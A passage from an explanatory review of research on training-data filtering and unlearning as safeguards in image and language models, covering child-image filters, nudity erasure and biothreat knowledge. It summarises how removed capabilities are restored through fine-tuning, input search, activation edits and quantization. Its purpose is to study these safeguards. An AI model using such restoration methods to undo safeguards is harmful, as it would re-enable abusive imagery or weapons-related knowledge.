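Standard scores of picture quality hardly changed, and the change was significant in only two cases. Creţu and colleagues therefore looked at mothers, women and playgrounds, three subjects that often appear with children.

The filtered LAION-Face model was much worse at drawing a playground. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and most faces in playground pictures are children's, so the filter had probably removed most of the playgrounds too. More than half of the pictures in CC3M have no people in them, and the model trained on filtered CC3M was not significantly worse at drawing playgrounds.

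Mothers looked 12.5 years older on CC3M and 8.8 years older on LAION-Face. They didn't become harder to draw, and on CC3M raters were more confident that they saw an adult woman, perhaps because the pictures had fewer children in them. On LAION-Face, pictures of women and mothers also looked more like paintings and less like photographs.

To test whether the filters' false positives caused these problems, the researchers trained two more models using filters that produced fewer of them. On LAION-Face, the mothers no longer looked older and the women no longer looked painted. On CC3M, new problems appeared, including significantly fewer playgrounds in the model's images. The researchers expect that a larger training set would make playgrounds easy to generate again but would not correct the bias in how mothers look, because a filter removes some kinds of mothers more often than others regardless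 of the dataset's size.

The shortage of people in Stable Diffusion 2.0 was a similar side effect of a filter on sexual content.

### Leftover pictures or new combinations

The filtered models may have learned about children from pictures the filter missed, or they may have combined other concepts they had learned. A better detector would help a developer only in the first case.

If individual faces are any guide, enough sexual images remained after filtering for a model to learn from. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures of a person or an art style Stable Diffusion needed in its training data before it could imitate them. Training new models on different numbers of pictures to find out would have cost an estimated $10 million per concept, even with an efficient search. They instead took sets of 400 people or styles,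 sorted them by how often each appeared in the training data, and looked for the point where imitation suddenly improved. That point was between 112 and 527 pictures, depending on the model and the set. The method assumes that every picture contributes equally to what the model learns. Verma and colleagues doubt this, because people who mostly appear in group photographs were harder to imitate.

If the limit for children in general were also about 500 pictures, a detector for CC3M would have to catch 99.7% of the pictures of children. In a collection of 2.3 billion pictures with the same share of children, it would have to catch 99.9997%. The true limit could be quite different, because children vary more than one actor's face does, which would raise it, but also resemble adults, which would lower it.

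Even a perfect detector could be insufficient, because a model may be able to combine concepts it has only seen separately. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this ability, called composition, in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using drawings of simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, and the training data contained only some of the eight combinations.

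The model first learned to draw the combinations in its training data. About halfway through the period described, it could also draw combinations that differed from those in one property. Then, rather suddenly, it began to draw small blue triangles, which differed from every training example in at least two properties.

Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden step by the need to have every skill at once. If a model has a chance p of picking up a skill in each step of training, the chance that it has all n skills after t steps is

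(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

The part inside the outer brackets is the attempts formula, with training steps in place of pictures. With p = 0.1, a model has a 52% chance of having any one skill after 7 steps, but only a 14% chance of having all three. After 22 steps, those chances rise to 90% and 73%. A model can therefore fail at a combination for a long time and then manage it without having seen any new kind of picture. This means a test early in training is weak evidence of what the finished model can do.

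The same experiments also give some support for filtering. When the researchers varied the number of training examples that showed a property, the model learned to change colour from about 10 examples but needed more to learn to change shape. They conclude that a filter need not be perfect, as long as it leaves too few examples for the model to learn from.

Composition has limits too. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also trained models from scratch on simple drawings. The models were better at producing new combinations of properties when they had seen many different combinations a few times each than when they had seen a few combinations many times. Web images are extremely varied, even after filtering, so training on them probably helps a model combine what it has learned in new ways.

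The models did much worse when a single property had to go beyond its range in the training pictures. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw circles with a radius of 3 or 24 pixels, but failed at 1 pixel and at 27 or more. More training pictures didn't help.

The age shift in the study by Creţu and colleagues would fit this pattern. A model that has seen mostly adults has to go beyond its usual range to draw somebody much younger, and the filtered models got only as young as about 15 on average. But the pictures left in the training data could also explain the shift, if the detector missed teenagers more often than small children.

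The answer is even less clear for sexual content. A nude figure might only require a new combination of skin and body shapes that remain in the filtered data, which a model could make, or it might need details that the filter removed completely, which the model probably couldn't produce.

### Teaching a model something it has never seen

Creţu and colleagues also asked what a perfect filter would achieve. They simulated one by choosing a concept that didn't exist when Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character, came out in November 2022, so no picture of it can have been in the training data.

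The model did not draw a recognisable Sprigatito when prompted with the character's name or with any of 20 written descriptions. After brief training on pictures of the character, it drew Sprigatito wearing glasses, as asked, in 87 of 100 pictures.

The name might have helped, because it contains the Spanish word for a small cat, so the researchers repeated the test with the letters scrambled. At first the model could draw the character but couldn't reliably add the glasses. Once the training covered more of the model, the model succeeded in 85 of 100 pictures. One member of the team judged all the pictures, which is a weak check, but a recognisable cartoon character leaves less room for disagreement than a person's age does.

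Sprigatito is also an easy concept for a model that can already draw cats and cartoons. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tested a broader gap by training a model on 9.1 million photographs after filtering out art as thoroughly as they could. A manual check of 10,000 pictures found art in about 0.7% of them, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, but no paintings. They also trained the autoencoder from scratch and used a text encoder trained only on text, so that neither part could supply information about what paintings look like.

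They then taught this model the styles of 17 artists from a small set of paintings each. In a study, 42 raters chose its pictures 76.2% of the time over those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the artist's name alone. This comparison was a little unfair to Stable Diffusion, which had no extra training. But when both models received the same kind of training and restyled existing pictures, raters liked the results about equally, so Stable Diffusion's earlier training on millions of artworks gave it little or no advantage.

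Filtering still limited what the model could do without such training. A technique that copies a style by drawing on what a model has already learned scored 0.47 for style similarity when applied to Stable Diffusion, but only 0.22 when applied to the filtered model.

Some concepts are harder to add. In one experiment by Okawa and colleagues, the training data linked shape, colour and size in a misleading way, and the model kept drawing small triangles when it should have drawn circles. Further training on the missing combinations didn't fix this, and sometimes made the model lose what it had already learned. But their models were tiny, and a large image model has many more related concepts to build on.

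These results weaken the case for both filtering and erasure in open-weight models. If a concept the model has never seen takes so little training to add, even durable removal doesn't keep it out of a model that anyone can train. Creţu and colleagues therefore suggest aiming instead for open models that take about as much effort to alter successfully as to train from scratch. None of the filtered models they tested came close to that target.

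### How far the results carry over

The models in this study were small, and CC3M has about a thousandth as many pictures as the collection used to train the first Stable Diffusion. Creţu and colleagues argue that filtering would work less well at full scale, because the filter would miss more pictures and the model would be better at generalising. They point out that the larger of their two collections, LAION-Face, needed 9 attempts instead of 12. This is weak evidence, because LAION-Face also consists entirely of pictures with faces, and the filter missed twice as large a share of the children in it. Their argument that the filter would miss more pictures is sound without it, at least until detectors improve a great deal.

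The simplicity of glasses matters most for the attempt counts. A combination that changes the whole figure is probably harder for a model to compose, so the real numbers could be well above 12. The simplicity matters less for the results after further training, because the filtered models quickly regained the ability to draw children in general, and the other half of the combination had never been filtered out.

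The hardest objection to answer is that the researchers filtered out pictures of children, while developers such as Stability AI filtered out sexual content. Some of the findings should hold for either filter. Any detector that misses a few per cent of a large collection leaves many pictures behind, and teaching a model a new character or painting style is equally easy whichever concept the filter targets. But the attempt counts and side effects can't be applied to filters for sexual content. Sexual content is harder to define than childhood, which makes it harder to filter, but it may also be harder for a model to piece together from the remaining pictures.

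An experiment on adult nudity could answer much of this without the legal barrier that surrounds CSAM. Researchers would train several large models that differ only in filtering, with one unfiltered, one filtered in the usual way, and others filtered more and more strictly. They would count the attempts each model needs to produce nudity, using a judge checked against human raters. This would show how few nude pictures have to remain before the ability disappears, or whether composition preserves it even when almost none do.

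Researchers would then erase nudity from the unfiltered model and measure how much training each model needs to produce it. The strictly filtered models would show how much training a model needs when it has never seen nudity, a baseline that the studies of erasure lack. If all the models learned within hours, the difference between erasure and filtering would hardly matter to anyone who publishes a model's weights.

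Researchers will have to keep using stand-ins for CSAM, but they could use several of increasing difficulty. One example is a child in a spacesuit, which changes the whole figure and often hides the face. Creţu and colleagues note that harder combinations may require larger training sets, since the test is meaningless if the unfiltered model can't draw them either.

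## What language models show about durable unlearning

Researchers have several times compared language models that were trained to forget something with models that never saw it, a baseline that the image studies of erasure lack. The language model researchers usually try to remove technical knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer system.

Many of them measure this knowledge with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless subjects closely related to the dangerous ones. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

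### Unlearned knowledge comes back quickly

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning removes more than ordinary safety fine-tuning does. They compared three versions of a language model with seven billion weights. Two were made with unlearning methods: RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations when a text concerns a hazardous subject, and NPO, which trains the model away from hazardous answers. The third was fine-tuned to refuse using DPO, the preference technique that AlignGuard applies to image models.

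The researchers took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so refusals couldn't lower the score. All their tests assumed access to the weights. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, on which the unedited model scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Input search | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
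| Removing certain directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Training on 10 examples without the hazardous material | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

RMU had lowered the model's score by 34.5 percentage points, and training on ten harmless examples restored 31.7 of them, or 92%. The same training restored 80% of the loss after safety fine-tuning and 66% after NPO. Ten examples can't teach a model a field of biology, so it must have kept most of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. Łucki and colleagues conclude that the unlearning methods mainly obscure knowledge, as safety fine-tuning does. Image models show the same weakness when erased celebrities return after training on other people's faces.

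NPO resisted best, but it lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it by only one point. Some of the score recovered after NPO may not reflect knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% on WMDP's biology questions, the same score that the NPO model reached after the input search. The RMU model's 61.6% is too high for that explanation. But a model can score well on multiple-choice questions without being a useful assistant. Łucki and colleagues found that some inputs restored most of the RMU model's score without restoring its ability to hold a conversation.

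A more recent survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), offers an explanation for the fast recovery. It says standard NPO leaves a model at a "sharp" minimum, where the unlearning works but a small change to the weights undoes it. Such a change doesn't require training. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when the model is compressed to four bits per weight, a common way to run models on smaller computers. Four bits allow only 16 values, so rounding may erase the small changes that unlearning made.

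### A test with independent facts

As with image models, retraining a language model on what it was supposed to lose may simply teach it again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way to avoid this problem.

They start from a strict definition. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the final weights would look no different had the true answer been the other year. In symbols, with Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning process,

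I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in four steps:

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that don't follow from one another. One is that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, another that Pac-Man came out in 1980.
2. They apply an unlearning method to all the facts.
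3. They retrain the model on four fifths of them, 628 in all.
4. They test it on the remaining 157, which the retraining never mentioned.

Knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help anyone work out the date of a coronation. So if the model is retrained on some of the unlearned facts and then correctly answers questions about the others, that information must have survived in its weights.

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the remaining facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the unlearned model gets 72% and the original gets 80%, the recovery rate is 90%. The researchers tested three unlearning methods: RMU, one that raises the model's error on the unwanted facts, and one that trains the model on wrong answers. For facts learned in the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% in every case where unlearning had done little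 damage to other knowledge.

The rate slightly overstates the recovery because guessing alone gives 25%. Subtracting 25 from both numbers in the example lowers the rate from 90% to about 85%, which is still most of the knowledge. Stronger unlearning didn't help much either. The removed dates still came back when RMU was set so high that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%.

For one set of facts, Deeb and Roger also tested a baseline model that had never been trained on the facts. They invented people and gave them random birth years. After training on some of these birth years, the baseline model scored at most 31.2% on the rest, so the retraining itself provided almost no information about them.

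The invented birthdays also produced an exception. The researchers taught them to a model by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, close to what guessing would give, though it stayed high for RMU. Facts that a model picked up in a short extra round of training may lie closer to the surface and be easier to remove. Tests that first teach a model fictional facts and then unlearn them can therefore make a method look better than it is. (In an earlier version of the study, these birthdays seemed to return as well. A reviewer's question revealed that some names appeared twice with different years, and the recovery largely disappeared once the researchers had corrected this.)

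A low score after retraining on other facts doesn't prove removal, since an edit might hide each fact separately, so that retraining on others wouldn't recover it. To see how selectively facts could be hidden, Deeb and Roger built a model that concealed some birthdays while still giving others. Hiding them cut the model's accuracy on those birthdays from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

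The method needs a list of separate facts, and many abilities can't be broken down that way. Deeb and Roger give programming as an example. Making nude pictures is another, because a model that relearns one kind has learned much of what it needs for the rest. Faces are closer to a list of separate facts, and the celebrity test on image models follows nearly the same logic as this method.

### Why good behaviour isn't enough

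An unlearning method might fail because the resulting model doesn't behave enough like one that never learned the material. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the two behave almost identically.

Researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English only, to show how a model without Korean responds to Korean text. They then trained the first model to reproduce the second one's outputs until the two hardly differed, so no test of outputs alone could have separated them. When both were retrained on Korean, the first model still learned it much faster than the second. The result was the same for a model made to forget multiplication and division.

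The researchers also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model. The new network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. This copying, called distillation, passes on what a model does, but not the unused knowledge in its weights.

This suggests a way to make ordinary unlearning last. A developer first suppresses an ability with an existing method, then distils the suppressed model into a new network. In the experiments on Korean and arithmetic, the new networks resisted relearning far better than the suppressed models, and some resisted it nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Matching such a model is the test for durable removal, and few other unlearning methods have come close.

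Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_suppressed + α × β × N

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how far the model moves towards a fresh start. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 that meets a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. At α = 0 nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1 nothing of the old weight remains. Higher values of α gave more resistance and took more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60–80% of the computing, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

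The result on dangerous knowledge was weaker. On WMDP, with an existing model of two billion weights, the method slowed relearning but lowered the general-knowledge score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used text equal to 0.015% of the model's original training data. That explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a longer repair.

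The mechanism doesn't depend on language, so a developer could try distilling an erased image model into a new one. The new model would copy any nudity the erased model still produced on the distillation prompts, so the first edit would have to remove nudity well.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Other researchers have tried to build resistance into a language model's weights by simulating later retraining, as meta-unlearning and ResAlign do for image models. One such method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance).

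O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use TAR, partly because of earlier independent tests by Che and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). O'Brien's group reports that both teams found TAR held up poorly under fine-tuning, made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Deeb and Roger note that TAR's developers had already shown it was vulnerable to retraining that changes only a small set of weights.

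Deeb and Roger also tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful material. After trying many ways of retraining the model, they recovered as much as they did by retraining the original. A defence that stops the attacks its developers simulated may still fail against slightly different ones, so the developers' own tests are weak evidence that it works.

*DETER* (2026) aims to suppress a field of knowledge during the model's initial training, so that learning it later takes more fine-tuning.

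### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the text

The most encouraging results come from filtering training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the data. For another, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, which excluded about 8–9% of documents. A gentler version sent such documents from the last stage of training to a classifier, which restored about half of them. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

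The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on biothreat questions. When the researchers left out the answer options and compared the probability of each answer separately, the filtered models scored at about chance.

The researchers then retrained the models on biothreat-related papers for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than in any earlier study they could find. By their estimate, the filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models protected after training. Training on harmless encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text.

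Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar advantage using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They tried removing single words and phrases as well as whole documents, since a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, picked up some French from quotations. After they filtered out words and phrases, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

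O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and put a passage containing the answer to each in the prompt. Filtered models answered well because they could still use information that was not in their training data. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering worked better than either defence alone. No model withstood retraining combined with a passage in the prompt.

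These models were small by 2026 standards and weren't trained as assistants. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out a plan. O'Brien and colleagues also accept that 10,000 steps isn't many. One of their retraining runs took about 17 hours, and anyone who can do that can probably train for longer.

### Unlearned models against models that were never taught

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (November 2026) directly compared models that had unlearned a skill with models that were never taught it. They trained small models to predict moves in chess games. Some received no training signal for positions where the king was in check, so they had to learn the correct replies from other positions. Others learned the skill first and then lost it because the researchers either stopped training it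 or applied unlearning.

The researchers matched the models for general progress and for how often they chose a legal reply, then taught them all to respond to check. Models that had never been taught this needed 5–20 times as much training as models that had the ability removed. By that measure, the removal was far from durable.

The two kinds of model also differed when training continued without any signal to check replies against. Models that had lost the skill through gradient ascent, an unlearning method, recovered most of it within 12 steps, while models that had never been taught it hardly changed. Comparing the resurgence with this baseline confirms that the skill came from the weights.

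The size of the gap depends on the skill and on how well the removal worked. For subject-verb agreement, never-taught models needed only 0.8–2.7 times as much training as models put through removal, but the removal hadn't reduced the skill to the never-taught level.

The same study weakens the case for filtering. A chess model that had never been taught the skill needed only a small fraction of the training that a new model needed to learn it, because it had already learned much of the skill from ordinary games. To check that the model didn't simply learn any new rule quickly, Marosi and Antal taught it an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty, which took 2.4–16 times as long.

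The advantage grew as models improved. The researchers trained a language model with seven billion weights but held back the training signal for the capitals of countries. Starting from three successive points late in its training, the model learned the capitals with 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the text that a new model needed. Another model of that size had seen only 3% of the usual documents about Rust, a programming language. It closed half the gap to an unfiltered model with 2.1% of the text that the unfiltered model had needed to reach that level.

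These findings are consistent with those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose 300 million tokens were 0.055% of the original training data, while the Rust model received up to 13% of its own. The result from O'Brien and colleagues therefore sets a lower limit on how much training is needed to undo the filter. Marosi and Antal also report that Rathi and Radford could restore the filtered medical knowledge with less than 0.2% of the original amount of text, and that this share fell as models grew, even though larger filtered models lag further behind their unfiltered counterparts.

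Chess, Rust and capital cities are very different subjects from weapons, and many of the results rest on a single run. There is little evidence from biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that retraining Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, on the viral genomes its developers had excluded improved some risky abilities. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody can tell how much the filtering had reduced those abilities.

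### What carries over from images to language

Sexual images and dangerous knowledge differ in ways that affect how long a safeguard lasts.

| Question | Sexual images | Dangerous technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| How much data does the ability take? | Probably little, for a model that already draws people | In one test, 300 million tokens didn't restore it to a filtered model |
| Is that data easy to get? | Yes, for adult content | Often not, since it takes experts to write or select it |
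| Are parts learned separately enough? | For simple combinations, yes; untested for nudity | In part, because general knowledge helps but some facts can't be guessed |
| What counts as success? | One convincing picture | A long procedure that is correct throughout |

The doubts about erasure in image models also apply to language models, where the evidence for them is stronger because the studies use independent facts and models that were never taught the material. The language studies also make it more likely that image models keep what they seem to have lost after erasure, though most tests on image models can't prove it.

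The pessimism about filtering doesn't carry over so easily to language models. An image model needed only brief training to learn a cartoon character it had never seen, but a field such as virology contains thousands of facts that general skill can't supply. The training material is also harder to find. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for producing the WMDP questions and texts. They suspect that truly dangerous material would be even harder to put together, and add that nobody knows how good it would have to be. Adult sexual pictures, by contrast, are free and plentiful. Pictures of child abuse are illegal to possess, but in the filtering experiment on children, the developer had removed ordinary pictures of children, which are everywhere.

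Repeated attempts may also help a user less with language than with images. A filtered image model that succeeds in a quarter of attempts is nearly as useful as one that always succeeds, because the user can see which picture came out as intended. But if a language model gets each step of a 20-step procedure right 90% of the time, the whole procedure is correct in only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of attempts, and a beginner can't tell which those are. A partial loss of knowledge may therefore protect more in language than in images. The experiments didn't test this, because they used separate questions rather than whole procedures.

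Filtering's success in protecting a language model against biothreat questions is also no reason to expect it to protect open image models. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from few documents, from propensities such as writing toxic text, which require no particular facts. When they tested another group's language models, those trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. Drawing a nude is more like writing toxic text than answering virology questions, since a rough result will do and the visual elements are common. If this distinction is right, sexual text and images are among the harder kinds of content to prevent through filtering.

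### Whether removal is the right goal

Some critics doubt that better unlearning would solve the problem. O'Brien and colleagues describe the field's difficulties as conceptual as well as technical, citing *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* by Cooper and colleagues.

One difficulty is deciding what to remove. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning for privacy has a clear target: a person asks a company to delete certain records, and the resulting model should be like one trained without them. An ability has no such list of records. A model trained on chess games without a single check still learned much of how to respond to a check, so deleting every example of a skill would leave part of it in place. Deleting everything that contributes to a dangerous ability in biology would mean deleting much of ordinary biology.

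A model can also give a harmful answer that isn't stored in its weights, as the questions with a passage in the prompt show. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. Removing information from the weights limits what a model knows, but what it can write also depends on the information in its prompt.

The best reply is that removal can be one of several defences. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find or search for a dangerous document could read it without a model, so the model adds little. They recommend combining filtering with other defences, and suggest that the developer of a closed service could give only trusted users access to a database of the filtered knowledge. Deeb and Roger concede that making information hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety. They still prefer to aim for removal, because researchers keep overestimating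 how well a hidden ability will stay hidden.

The reply is convincing for a model that only repeats a document. It is weaker for one that can explain the document to a beginner, correct its mistakes or combine it with ten others, and models keep getting better at these tasks. It hardly works for sexual images of real people, because someone who uploads an ordinary photograph to an image editor supplies only a face and a clothed body, and the model adds everything that makes the result abusive.
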